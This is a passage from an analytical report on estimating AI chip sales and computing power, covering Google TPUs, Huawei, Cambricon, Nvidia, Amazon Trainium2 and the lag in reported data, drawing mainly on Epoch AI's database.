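| v4 | $1,100–1,500 | $2,700–4,500 | $3,400 | 0.14 | 41,000 |
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 | 0.20 | 74,000 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 | 0.46 | 77,000 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 | 0.93 | 230,000 |
| v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 | 2.3 | 190,000 |

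Outside price estimates mostly agree with Epoch's. One semiconductor research firm put the v5e at $3,000, the v5p at $6,000 and the v6e at $4,000. It put the v7 at $8,000, while *The Information* reported $12,000 and another analyst estimated $13,000. If $8,000 is right, Google got 50% more v7s for its money than Epoch's median price implies.

A billion dollars spent on v7s buys over three times as much computing power as a billion spent on Nvidia's B300s, partly because Broadcom takes a smaller margin than Nvidia. A $1 billion error in the estimate of Google's spending therefore changes the estimated world total about three times as much as the same error in Nvidia's revenue.

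### Which generation was in production

To divide Google's spending among TPU models, an estimator has to know when production moved from each generation to the next. Nvidia usually sells two generations at the same time for several quarters. Epoch AI believes TPU production switches much faster, with very little overlap.

It models two parallel production lines. One makes cheaper chips suited to running finished models. In that line, the v5e replaced the v4 during 2023, and the v6e replaced the v5e in late 2024. The other line makes chips with more memory, suited to training. It began with the v5p at the end of 2023 and moved to the v7 in the second half of 2025.

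Google's announcements help date these switches, because a TPU usually enters production before or around the time Google offers customers a preview. The v5e, for example, was in volume production several months before its preview in August 2023. But Google says little about how much of each model it buys, so Epoch relied heavily on conversations with TPU experts and analysts. Readers can't check those conversations, which makes the mix of models the least verifiable part of the TPU estimate.

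The switch to the v6e had a large effect on the estimates for 2024. According to the January database, Google's spending on TPUs rose by 43% between the first and last quarters of that year and the number of chips by 22%, but their computing power rose by 133%. In the last quarter, the v6e accounted for 30% of the spending and 57% of the computing power.

### The revision of January 29, 2026

Epoch later concluded that its first model had moved too slowly from one chip version to the next. Epoch AI's *Changelog* lists the new assumptions, based on expert feedback. The v5e now disappears by the end of 2024, the v6e is dominant by the first quarter of 2025, and the v7 starts to replace the v6e in the third quarter. The v5p gets a larger share of 2024. Epoch also lowered its range for Broadcom's margin, from 65–75% to 55–70% for fiscal 2023 and from 50–70% to 50–65% for later years.

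These changes raised the estimates of TPUs' total computing power by 36%, but raised those of the number of chips by only 5.3% and of their total cost by 2.7%.

Total cost could hardly change because Broadcom's revenue largely determines it. The number of chips changed little because the two sets of changes had opposite effects on the average price. The faster switches to newer chips raised it, since newer chips cost more. Lower margins reduced it, since moving from the middle of the old margin range for recent years to the middle of the new one cuts every price by about 6%.

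Computing power depends on the mix of chips, as it does for Nvidia, but the gap between these two TPU generations is wider than the one between Hopper and Blackwell. A v6e costs Google 1.5 times as much as a v5e but performs 4.7 times as many operations per second, so each dollar moved from the older chip to the newer one buys about three times as much computing power. If Google spends $2 billion, half on each, and an estimator then reassigns $200 million from v5es to v6es, the estimated number of chips falls by 4% but the estimated computing power rises by 10%. In Epoch's revision, the average TPU became 29% more powerful and about 2% cheaper.

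A 36% change is large even compared with Epoch's own intervals. For the v6e in the last quarter of 2024, the 90% interval runs from 32% below the central estimate to 39% above it. A total over many quarters should be more stable than an estimate for one chip in one quarter, but an assumption about how fast production switches between chips affects every switch.

The mix of TPU models still matters in newer data. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that shipments in the third quarter of 2026 rose by about 65% in units but doubled in total computing power. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom had by then begun production shipments of the next model, the v8i, so estimators also have to work out when that switch happens.

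### Rival counts of Huawei's chips

Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and instead chooses among other people's counts. Through 2025, those counts cover two chips, the Ascend 910B and the newer 910C, which combines two logic dies in one package.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has the most detailed count and puts Huawei's shipments at 507,000 chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Epoch also collected figures from the brokerage Bernstein, the Chinese news outlet 36Kr, Bloomberg, the *Financial Times* and the US Commerce Department. The last column of the table below converts the 2025 figures to H100 equivalents (H100e), using Epoch's rates of about 0.35 for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C.

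| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 507,000, mostly 910B | 152,000 910B and 653,000 910C | 560,000 |
| Bernstein | 450,000 910B | 350,000 of each | 390,000 |
| 36Kr | About 400,000 910B | Not given | |
| Bloomberg | Not given | About 300,000 910C | 230,000, for the 910C only |
| *Financial Times* | 200,000 910B | Not given | |
| US Commerce Department | Not given | 200,000 in total | 70,000–150,000 |
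| Epoch AI's choice | 400,000 910B and 50,000 910C | 200,000 910B and 600,000 910C | 530,000 |

Bernstein's count for 2025 is only 13% below SemiAnalysis's, but it comes to about 30% less computing power because it has fewer 910Cs.

Epoch sided with SemiAnalysis on the 910C because SemiAnalysis's work is far more detailed and it knows the industry better. The detail allows its counts to be checked against the supply of parts, though it doesn't guarantee that they are right. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, and China acquired 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory. SemiAnalysis's counts for the two years require about 2 million dies and 8 million stacks, or 2.5 million and 10 million if a fifth of the chips fail in packaging. There were therefore enough parts for Huawei to make 805,000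 chips in 2025, even without any dies made in China, but this doesn't prove that it made that many. SemiAnalysis published its article in September, so its count for 2025 is partly a forecast.

The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips is hard to accept as a total. Patel and colleagues reject it because SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make over a million Ascend dies with less than 10% of its advanced capacity. Epoch suggests the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain, which would exclude those with TSMC dies or Korean memory. In that case, the two figures might not conflict.

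Revenue provides a separate check on the number of chips sold. *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to hit ~$12B in 2026*, by Wu in the *Financial Times*, reported that Huawei's AI chip revenue was $7.5 billion in 2025. If Huawei had sold only 200,000 chips, each would have brought in $37,500, about the price of an Nvidia B200, which has over three times the computing power of Huawei's 910C.

But the same revenue is also hard to reconcile with Epoch's figure. Spread over 800,000 chips, it comes to about $9,400 each. Epoch AI's database assumes $15,000 for a 910B and $20,000 for a 910C. At those prices, 2025 sales would have been worth $15 billion, twice what Wu reported. Either the assumed prices are far too high or Huawei sold closer to 400,000 chips. Some of the gap may come from chips that Huawei made but did not sell that year, including those it installed in its own data centers. On this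 evidence, 800,000 is a reasonable estimate of production but may be well above the number sold.

The database is also less precise about Huawei than its format suggests. It divides the 2024 totals evenly among the quarters, so the rows don't show when in 2024 the chips shipped. The intervals come with the note "Don't take them too literally."

Bernstein and SemiAnalysis disagree by under 2% of the computing power sold worldwide in 2025, but the difference matters much more for China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026) estimates that Chinese-designed chips supply about 904,000 H100e, and Huawei accounts for 78% of that. ChinaTalk took its Huawei numbers from Epoch, so its total does not independently support them.

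### Huawei in 2026

Forecasts of Huawei's 2026 output have risen. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected output to fall because Huawei's foreign memory would run out. They thought CXMT, China's main memory maker, could supply enough high-bandwidth memory for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Bloomberg then reported that Huawei planned to make far more. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* gives the plan as 600,000 910Cs. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* adds that Huawei planned up to 1.6 million *dies* across all models. Each 910C uses two dies, so that would be enough for at most 800,000 910Cs.

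In a 2026 report comparing Huawei with Nvidia, Epoch AI instead estimated 1.5 million Ascend chips for the year. It added up the chips that each source of memory could support:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
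| Ascend 950DT | Memory smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Epoch's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory is close to what Patel and colleagues had expected. Most of the difference comes from the 950PR, which uses slower memory that they had considered unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei's decision to use the slower memory also fits with heavy production in 2025. If the company had made only 200,000 chips that year, it would probably have had plenty of foreign memory left.

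Half of Epoch's total, 750,000 chips, is a company target, not a count. TrendForce attributes the figure to sources who spoke to Reuters, and Tom's Hardware also describes it as a production target. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, which matches Epoch's total but is also an expectation. The smuggling figures are weaker still, because Epoch inferred them from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors and an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. Epoch called the result "highly speculative".

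The 1.5 million chips come to about 880,000 H100e. That is 66% more computing power than in 2025, from 88% more chips. The new 950 models lower the average per chip because they perform only about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. An estimator who assumed that new chips are always stronger would therefore overstate Huawei's growth in computing power.

### Cambricon: starting from a unit count

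To find how many of the 117,436 units that Cambricon sold in 2025 were Siyuan 590s, its main AI chip, Epoch AI only has to remove the small chips that Cambricon sells for use outside data centers, known as edge chips. It does so using the growth rates and revenue breakdown in Cambricon's annual report:

1. Unit sales grew by 201.57% in 2025, so Cambricon sold about 38,900 units in 2024.
2. Production grew by 409.84%, so it made about 25,000 units in 2024. Epoch treats these as the year's Siyuan 590 sales, which leaves about 13,900 edge chips.
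3. Edge chips brought in 6.54 million yuan in 2024, or about 471 yuan ($65) each.
4. Edge revenue fell to 3.39 million yuan in 2025. At the same price, that is about 7,200 chips.
5. Subtracting them from 117,436 leaves about 110,200 Siyuan 590s.

The second step is questionable because it uses production of all products as a stand-in for sales of one, but outside estimates support the result. Analysts put 2024 shipments of the Siyuan 590 at 25,000 to 26,000. ByteDance reportedly bought about 20,000 of them, or about 80%. That share is close to the 79% of Cambricon's revenue that came from its largest customer, widely believed to be ByteDance.

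A mistake about edge chips would also have little effect on the estimate for 2025. If they sold for half the assumed price, there would be twice as many of them, and the count of Siyuan 590s would fall by less than 7%. Price uncertainty has about twice that effect on the count of Nvidia's B300s.

Dividing Cambricon's data center revenue by the number of chips gives an average price of about $6,400 per Siyuan 590 in 2024 and $8,500 in 2025. Epoch attributes the increase to the steep discount ByteDance got as the first big customer, and to growing demand from other buyers after the United States banned exports of Nvidia's H20. Press reports in September 2025 put the market price at 60,000 to 80,000 yuan, a range that starts just above the calculated average of 58,760 yuan.

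The annual report does not show when in the year the chips were sold. Epoch divides them among quarters in proportion to revenue, which would put too many chips in the later quarters if the price rose during 2025. ChinaTalk gives a higher total of 170,000 Cambricon chips to date, compared with about 135,000 in Epoch's figures for 2024 and 2025, but does not explain how it reached its total. The difference is tiny in computing power, since all the Siyuan 590s that Epoch counts for 2025 come to about 29,000 H100e, roughly what Nvidia sold per day in the third quarter of that year.

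## How firm the reported figures are

An *anchor* is a figure that a company has reported for a stated period and that an estimator uses to fix an estimate. One example is Nvidia's Compute revenue of $111.0 billion for February to October 2025. Revenue is known up to the latest anchor and has to be estimated after it. The number of chips sold and their computing power have to be estimated for both periods, because the number sold can't be determined from Nvidia's accounts.

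The newest figures are also estimates. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000 chips, a number Epoch worked out from Broadcom's reported revenue. Such estimates can change a lot later. In early 2026, Epoch raised its figure for TPU computing power by 36% and cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips by 44%, in both cases for quarters that had already ended.

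### Ranking the evidence

| Kind of evidence | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in a company's accounts | Nvidia's $111.0 billion of Compute revenue | The estimator still needs prices and the product mix |
| A company's statement of units | Nvidia's 4 million Hoppers | Rounding, unclear terms and unclear dates |
| An analyst's estimate | SemiAnalysis's 805,000 Huawei chips for 2025 | Readers usually can't see the whole model |
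| An inference from other facts | Epoch's first count of Trainium2 chips | Every assumption adds its own error |

Revenue is the firmest reported figure because auditors check it, although only once a year. Most chip counts start from quarterly accounts, which are unaudited, as Amazon (2026) noted in its results for the last quarter of 2025. Still, large companies rarely correct their revenue by enough to affect a chip count.

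A firm dollar figure may still not help count chips. In the same release, Amazon reported combined revenue from Trainium and Graviton, its general-purpose processor, at a rate of over $10 billion a year. An estimator can't divide this figure by a price per chip to count Trainium chips, because it includes Graviton and comes from renting the chips out.

Unit counts are closer to what an estimator wants, but companies usually give them in speeches, slides and press releases, where they can round numbers and use terms loosely. Cambricon is an exception, since its annual report gives a count that is exact to the unit.

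Analysts' estimates vary in quality. SemiAnalysis published enough detail for others to compare its count of Huawei chips with the supply of parts. Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and others didn't publish the models behind their Cambricon figures, so Epoch AI used those figures as single numbers without intervals.

Inferences from other facts are the weakest evidence, because they usually involve multiplying or dividing by several numbers that nobody has reported.

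### Nvidia's 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells

In late 2025, Jensen Huang presented a slide showing that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October, excluding China. Small text on the slide explained that Nvidia was counting each die as a GPU, and each Blackwell chip has two dies in one package. Most people, including Epoch, would count the 6 million Blackwell GPUs as 3 million chips.

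This way of counting can easily cause confusion. By Nvidia's rule, an NVL72 rack contains 144 GPUs, although its name refers to 72. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) describes its method as counting dies, but it counts 72 per rack. Combining the slide's 6 million with Epoch's performance ratio, which applies to a whole chip, would overstate Blackwell's computing power by a factor of two.

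The table compares Nvidia's statement with Epoch's model, leaving out the chips Nvidia designed for China.

| Generation | Epoch's model | Nvidia's statement | Difference in chips | Difference in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | −0.3 million | −0.3 million |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | +0.46 million | +1.16 million |
| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | +0.16 million | +0.86 million |

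Epoch's and Nvidia's total chip counts differ by only about 2%. The computing power differs more, because Epoch counts too many of the weaker chips and too few of the stronger ones, each of which is equivalent to about 2.53 H100s. Taken literally, Nvidia's statement implies about 0.86 million H100e more than Epoch counted, which is 7.5% of the Nvidia total in the late January 2026 database and nearly 5% of the world total.

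Rounding could explain the Hopper difference, since 4.3 million rounds to 4 million, but not the Blackwell difference. Epoch AI's 2.54 million Blackwells contain about 5.1 million dies, which Huang would have rounded to 5 million. Epoch AI adds that the chief executive of a listed company would probably round sales down. If Huang rounded both figures down, the true gap is at least 0.86 million H100e.

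Lower prices would narrow the gap with Huang's 3 million, but probably not close it. At the bottom of Epoch's price ranges, $33,000 for a B200 and $38,000 for a B300, the same revenue would imply about 2.86 million Blackwells. The upper limits of the intervals for all eight Blackwell rows in Epoch AI's database add up to 2.97 million. Adding upper limits tends to make an interval too wide, so unless Huang rounded up, the true count was above the range that Epoch considered 90% likely.

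Epoch may also have assigned too much revenue to Hopper. The 300,000 extra Hoppers represent about $8 billion. That would buy about 200,000 Blackwells and bring the count to about 2.75 million, or 5.5 million dies, which just rounds to 6 million. But $8 billion would be a large error when Epoch attributes only about $18 billion to Hopper for the first ten months of 2025, and Nvidia's executives were fairly specific about the split between Hopper and Blackwell.

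Another possibility is that Nvidia sold more standalone Blackwells, which are cheaper and less powerful than the rack versions Epoch assumes. If all 3 million were standalone chips, the gap in computing power would shrink to about 0.2 million H100e. This can't be the whole explanation, because most buyers got racks.

Epoch did not try to resolve the difference fully. The most likely explanations all imply that its January figure for Nvidia's computing power was too low, probably by less than 10%.

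### How the Hopper count stopped being a test

The close match for Hopper is weaker evidence for Epoch's method than it seems, because Epoch used Nvidia's statement to set its prices.

In January 2026, Epoch AI found a coding error that had applied higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended, which made its chip count too low. Correcting the error pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure. According to its changelog, Epoch then raised its price assumptions slightly, which left its estimate of total Hopper sales almost unchanged from before the correction.

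This was a reasonable use of the disclosure, since revenue and a unit count together give the average price. But once a model has been adjusted to fit a number, that number is no longer an independent check on the model.

The disclosure doesn't fix the price very precisely either. Epoch's estimate of Hopper revenue would mean 5 million chips at the $25,000 per chip that Huang's figures imply, or 4.3 million at Epoch's average price of about $29,000. To get 4 million, the price would have to be $31,500.

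Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia estimates, partly because Nvidia's disclosures of Hopper and Blackwell shipments corroborate them. Only the Blackwell disclosure is still an independent check, and Epoch's count was 15% below Nvidia's figure.

### How Epoch overestimated Trainium2

Amazon installs its Trainium chips in its own data centers, and the AI developer Anthropic is the largest user. When Epoch launched its database in January 2026, Amazon had not announced a total for Trainium2, so Epoch started from two large data centers built for Anthropic, one in New Carlisle, Indiana, and one near Canton, Mississippi. Epoch used satellite images and statements from Amazon to estimate that the two sites held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips.

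To calculate Epoch's total, Josh You and colleagues estimated that those two sites held about half of all Trainium2 chips. This gave a range of 2 million to 3 million chips, with a central estimate of 2.5 million.

They had some evidence that the share was large. Amazon's revenue from renting out Trainium2 grew by 150% in the third quarter of 2025, soon after the two sites began operating. That made it 2.5 times its earlier level, so about 60% of the quarter's revenue was new. But Anthropic had some older capacity elsewhere, and Amazon used Trainium chips for its own services.

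Morgan Stanley's estimate was much lower. In early 2025, the bank used TSMC's packaging capacity to forecast production of 1.1 million to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year. You et al. thought this looked too low, since the two sites alone seemed to hold 1.3 million.

The Trainium2 rows in Epoch AI's database had a note instead of 90% intervals: "Relatively confident that total Trainium2 shipments were >2M in 2024-2025".

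On February 5, 2026, Amazon announced that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". Epoch lowered its estimate to that number on March 23. It now considers Morgan Stanley's forecast "quite consistent" with the total, because about 300,000 chips from 2024 and 1.1 million from 2025 add up to 1.4 million.

The overestimate came mainly from the assumed share, but the count at the two sites was also too high. Epoch had counted 1 million chips at New Carlisle, in line with what Amazon planned to have online by the end of 2025. It later estimated 714,000 there and 320,000 in Mississippi, or about 1.03 million in total. If Amazon had 1.4 million chips, the two sites held 74% of them rather than the assumed half. By these figures, the wrong share accounts for about three-fifths of the overestimate and the site count for the rest.

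Even this breakdown is uncertain. Amazon's February release put Project Rainier, a name it often uses for New Carlisle alone, at "500,000+" chips. If New Carlisle had only 500,000, the two sites held about 820,000, or 59% of the total. Epoch's guess of half would then have been fairly close, and most of the error would have come from the site count.

Epoch AI also repeated the calculation with better inputs. It assumed that the two sites held 70% to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips, and that Anthropic used 60% to 90% of all Trainium2 chips. The result was 1.9 million chips, with a 90% interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure is near the bottom of that interval. The calculation matches it only if both shares are close to their upper limits, for example 85% and 87%. Epoch now relies mainly on Amazon's statement.

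### What "1.4 million chips landed" means

Amazon's number is far better evidence than the inference it replaced, but it has ambiguities of its own.

"Landed" could mean that the chips had arrived or that they were running. Amazon said in the same sentence that Trainium2 was "fully subscribed", meaning customers had taken all the available capacity, which suggests the chips were running. Converge Digest's *Amazon Q4 Highlights Accelerating AWS Infrastructure Spending* changed the word to "deployed", which is more specific than what Amazon said. If Amazon counted only running chips, the number delivered was higher than the reported figure.

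Amazon's press release gave the figure as 1.4 million chips, but management said "over 1.4 million" on the earnings call, according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*. The figure is therefore a minimum. It is probably close to the true count, because Amazon would have reported 1.5 million if it had reached that number.

The date of the 1.4 million figure is also unclear. The results covered the quarter that ended on December 31, but the figure appeared in a separate list of highlights since the previous earnings announcement. It is probably the count as of February 5, five weeks after the quarter ended. Epoch estimates that Amazon received about 650,000 Trainium2 chips in the second half of 2025, or 25,000 a week. At that pace, about 125,000 of the 1.4 million would have arrived after December.

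The uncertainty about "landed" would raise the year-end count, and the uncertainty about the date would lower it. Epoch therefore kept 1.4 million as its estimate for the end of 2025 and suggested an error of perhaps 10% either way. It left out the newer Trainium3, which Amazon said was already in use but did not count.

### The effect on the world total

Each Trainium2 is worth 0.674 H100e, so removing 1.1 million of them subtracts about 0.74 million H100e. That is 4% of the roughly 18 million H100e across all rows of the late January database, or 5% of the 15 million that Epoch announced when it launched the database. The change matters much more for estimates of Anthropic's computing power, since Anthropic probably uses most of Amazon's Trainium2 chips.

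The error is nearly the same size as the gap in the Nvidia estimate and in the opposite direction, so correcting both would change the world total by only about 0.1 million H100e. This is partly luck, but errors for different companies are more likely to offset each other than errors within one company, because a mistake about Amazon's data centers, for example, has nothing to do with Nvidia's prices.

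### How many independent counts there are

Matching totals from several sources are only reassuring if the sources used different evidence, and for AI chips they often didn't. The Decoder's figure of 15 million H100e comes from Epoch. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a graphic comparing chip sellers, almost certainly uses Epoch's data as well. It lists 132,000 H100e for Huawei in the last quarter of 2025, which matches Epoch's database to the nearest thousand. It lists 221,000 for Amazon, compared with 388,000 in Epoch's January database, so it seems to use the corrected Trainium2 count.

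Epoch's other databases don't provide independent totals either. One divides the estimated chip sales among the chips' owners, so any error in the sales estimates carries over. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses some outside evidence, such as OpenAI's disclosure that its computing capacity drew 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024. But converting gigawatts into chips requires knowing which chips OpenAI uses, and Epoch infers that from its estimates of what Nvidia sold.

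Data centers are a more independent source, because satellite images don't depend on chip prices. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in September 2026 that its data covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. But that percentage can't be used to check the world total, because Epoch needed a world total to calculate it. The Trainium2 estimate went wrong at a similar step, where Epoch had to guess how much lay outside the sites it could see.

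SemiAnalysis has the most serious rival count, but it sells its Accelerator Industry Model to subscribers, so most readers can't compare the totals. Some evidence suggests the model is good. In *TPUv7*, SemiAnalysis says it told clients in early September 2025 that Anthropic wanted at least 1 million TPUs, a month before Anthropic and Google confirmed the deal. But firms advertise their successes, and one correct report about a customer doesn't show that the chip counts are right.

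Epoch's total isn't fully independent of SemiAnalysis's, because Epoch uses SemiAnalysis's figures for H100 prices, Blackwell rack prices, the growth of Trainium2 production and the number of Huawei chips. If the two totals agreed, some of that agreement would come from these shared inputs.

Other public estimates mostly cover one company or measure something else. The research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million of its own chips in 2024, but it didn't say how many were Trainium2. If about 300,000 were, the other 1 million were older chips, while a SemiAnalysis chart implies that Amazon deployed only about 200,000 older chips that year. Air Street Press counts how often research papers mention each chip. Nvidia has about 91% of those mentions but only about 63% of the computing power in Epoch's January database, so mentions are a poor guide to sales.

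The best tests are therefore numbers from companies that Epoch had not already used in its model. Epoch's Blackwell count was 15% below Nvidia's, and its Trainium2 count was 79% above Amazon's. Its Huawei figures imply twice the reported AI chip revenue for 2025, though that revenue figure came from the press. Three cases are too few to give a reliable error rate. But Nvidia accounts for so much of the world total that a 7.5% error in its computing power changes the total about as much as a 79% error in Trainium2's.

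## Why the newest months are missing from the data

On December 6, 2026, Nvidia's newest sales figures were six weeks old, and Broadcom's were four months old. This delay is the *source lag*, the time between the last date that reported data cover and the date for which someone wants a figure. It builds up because the company's quarter has to end, the company has to report its results, an estimator such as Epoch has to turn them into a chip count, and the reader has to notice the new count.

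### From a sale to a published count

| Evidence | Period ended | Company reported | Epoch updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's latest quarter | October 25, 2026 | November 17, after 23 days | November 24, after 7 more |
| Broadcom's latest quarter | August 2, 2026 | September 2, after 31 days | November 4, after 63 more |
| Amazon's Trainium2 count | About December 31, 2025 | February 5, 2026, after 36 days | March 23, after 46 more |

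Nvidia reports quickly, and Epoch AI updated its chip sales files a week after Nvidia's report, presumably to include the new quarter. The longest part of the delay is often the wait for the quarter to end. Nvidia's revenue from chips sold on July 27, the first day of that quarter, became public after 113 days, compared with 23 days for chips sold on the last day.

The lag grows by one day each day until the company reports a new quarter, and then it drops. On November 16, Nvidia's newest figures ended on July 26 and were 113 days old. The next day, Nvidia released figures that ended on October 25, which cut the lag to 23 days. Two people who look up "the latest data" in the same week can therefore get figures a quarter apart.

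An article also leaves out any data released after it is published. On October 29, Epoch AI published a new estimate of how fast chip sales are growing. Its Nvidia data ended in July and was already 95 days old. Nvidia reported the next quarter 19 days later, but someone who read the article on December 6 still saw data that ended 133 days earlier.

A fiscal quarter can have the same label as a calendar quarter but cover different months. Josh You estimates that TPU shipments reached 2 million H100e in "Q3 2026". Broadcom had not reported any later results when the estimate came out, so this probably means its fiscal third quarter, which ran from May 4 to August 2, rather than July through September. Reading it as the calendar quarter would make the data seem two months newer than they are.

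### Fitting fiscal quarters to the calendar

Nvidia's fiscal quarters end in late January, April, July and October, and Broadcom's end about a week later. Epoch AI converts these to calendar quarters by assuming that each company sells chips at a constant rate within a fiscal quarter, as in the B300 example earlier. It calls this method "simple but slightly imperfect", since sales usually grow.

The error from assuming a constant sales rate within each fiscal quarter depends on how much of the calendar quarter the data cover. If sales grow 2.5 times a year, Nvidia sells about 26% more per day at the end of a fiscal quarter than at the start. The last 26 days of a 91-day quarter would then account for 30.9% of its sales, rather than the 28.6% (26/91) implied by a constant rate. A constant-rate estimate for those 26 days alone is therefore about 8% too low.

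For a complete calendar quarter, the errors nearly cancel because the estimate is too low for the end of one fiscal quarter and too high for the beginning of the next. At the same growth rate, the total is about 0.5% too high.

The assumption that sales are spread evenly over a quarter works less well for a single chip model, because sales of a new chip rise much faster than total sales. Epoch AI dates the first B300 shipments to mid-2025, but its January 2026 database lists 215,000 B300s as sold before July 1. That is 70% of the B300s Nvidia sold in the fiscal quarter from April 28 to July 27, because 70% of the days fell before July. Most of them probably shipped later. The total in H100 equivalents (H100e) hardly changes, because Nvidia would have sold B200s in the earlier weeks instead, and Epoch gives both chips the same weight.

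According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion in its current quarter, 12% more than in the quarter before. But the current quarter has an extra week, so revenue per week would rise by only about 4%. An estimator who spread the revenue over the usual 91 days instead of 98 would overstate daily sales by almost 8%. The extra week also delays the next report. If Nvidia again reports 23 days after the quarter ends, its October data will be about 120 days old by the time newer data appears.

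### The unfinished fourth quarter of 2025

A *vintage* is the version of an estimate that was current on a given date. In the late January 2026 vintage of Epoch AI's database, Nvidia sold 2.37 million H100e in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.72 million in the fourth. The fourth-quarter figure is lower because the data ended on October 26 and so covered only 26 of the quarter's 92 days.

The obvious correction is to scale the 26 days up to a full quarter:

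0.72 million × 92 ÷ 26 = 2.56 million H100e

A later version of the data covers the complete quarter. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives 2.96 million H100e for Nvidia. Epoch AI has published how much buyers spent on each chip that quarter, and dividing that spending by Epoch's prices also gives 2.96 million. The match confirms that both figures come from the same version of the data, but not that 2.96 million is correct. The scaled estimate was 14% below that figure.

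Epoch assumes a constant sales rate, so its figure for the 26 days of October is 26/91 of everything Nvidia sold from July 28 to October 26, not a separate measurement of October sales. Scaling that figure up to the full fourth quarter assumes that Nvidia kept selling through December at the average rate of a period centered on September 11. The middle of the fourth quarter came about 66 days later. If sales grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, they grow by 18% in 66 days. Adding 18% to 2.56 million gives 3.02 million, which is within 2% of the later figure.

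Scaling up the October 1 to 26 figures to the full quarter gets the mix of chips more wrong than the total. It would give about 82,000 Hopper chips, but the later vintage has only about 23,000, based on $0.61 billion of spending. The January vintage had the same number for October 1 to 26 alone, so Epoch apparently counted no Hopper sales after October 26. Blackwell's computing power was 19% higher than scaling would suggest.

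The other designers' figures were incomplete or wrong in different ways. All amounts below are in millions of H100e.

| Designer | Data in the January vintage ended | January vintage | Scaled to a full quarter | Later vintage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | October 26 | 0.72 | 2.56 | 2.96 |
| Google | November 2 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Amazon | Full quarter, estimated | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Huawei | Full quarter, estimated | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
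| AMD | September | No rows | No rows | 0.23 |
| Total | | 1.55 | 3.93 | 4.52 |

World sales had risen, but anyone who plotted the January vintage without checking the dates would have seen them fall by 60% in one quarter, from 3.9 million H100e to 1.55 million. Google's scaled figure was 13% too low, almost the same error as Nvidia's and probably for the same reason. Amazon's was too high because Epoch had not yet corrected its Trainium2 count.

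The database marks the Nvidia and Google rows as incomplete, but it has no AMD rows for that quarter, so a reader could easily miss that the total excludes AMD's chips.

### How much of the stock the data leave out

As in the calculation for retired chips, a stock that grows by a factor *g* each year was 1 ÷ *g*ᴸ of its present size *L* years ago. If the newest data are *L* years old, companies have sold the rest since, so

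unreported share = 1 − *g*⁻ᴸ

At 2.5 times a year and a lag of half a year, this is 1 − 2.5^(−0.5), or 37%.

| Age of the newest data | Unreported share at 2.5 times a year | Unreported share at 3.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 10% | 13% |
| 3 months | 20% | 26% |
| 6 months | 37% | 45% |
| 9 months | 50% | 59% |
| 1 year | 60% | 70% |

Both growth rates come from Epoch and describe quarterly sales. The lower one covers the period since 2024, and the higher one covers the period since 2022.

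These are shares of *today's* stock. To update the last reported total, an estimator multiplies it by *g*ᴸ, which is 1.58 for a half-year gap if the stock grows 2.5-fold a year. The unreported chips make up 37% of today's stock, which is equal to 58% of the reported total. Adding only 37% to the reported total would make the estimate about 13% too low.

The formula assumes that the stock and quarterly sales have been growing at the same steady rate, which was roughly true in 2025. The stock grew from a little over 12 million H100e in the middle of the year to about 20 million at the end, so roughly 40% of the year-end stock was less than six months old. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled that year. At that growth rate, the formula puts the share at 42%.

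A slowdown after the data end would only modestly reduce the unreported share of the stock. If sales had been growing by a factor of 2.5 a year and then stayed flat for six months, the unreported share would be 31%, compared with 37% if growth had continued. Most of the missing stock comes from sales continuing at their latest pace rather than from further growth.

A sudden jump in one company's sales can cause a larger error in the estimate for that company. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, sales rise by 26% per quarter, but You estimates that the computing power of TPU shipments doubled in one quarter. Extrapolating from the previous quarter's shipments of about 1 million H100 equivalents would have given about 1.26 million, while the estimate based on Broadcom's results was 2 million.

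### What companies had reported by December 6, 2026

| Designer | Newest evidence | Published | Time not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Revenue to October 25, 2026 | November 17, 2026 | 6 weeks |
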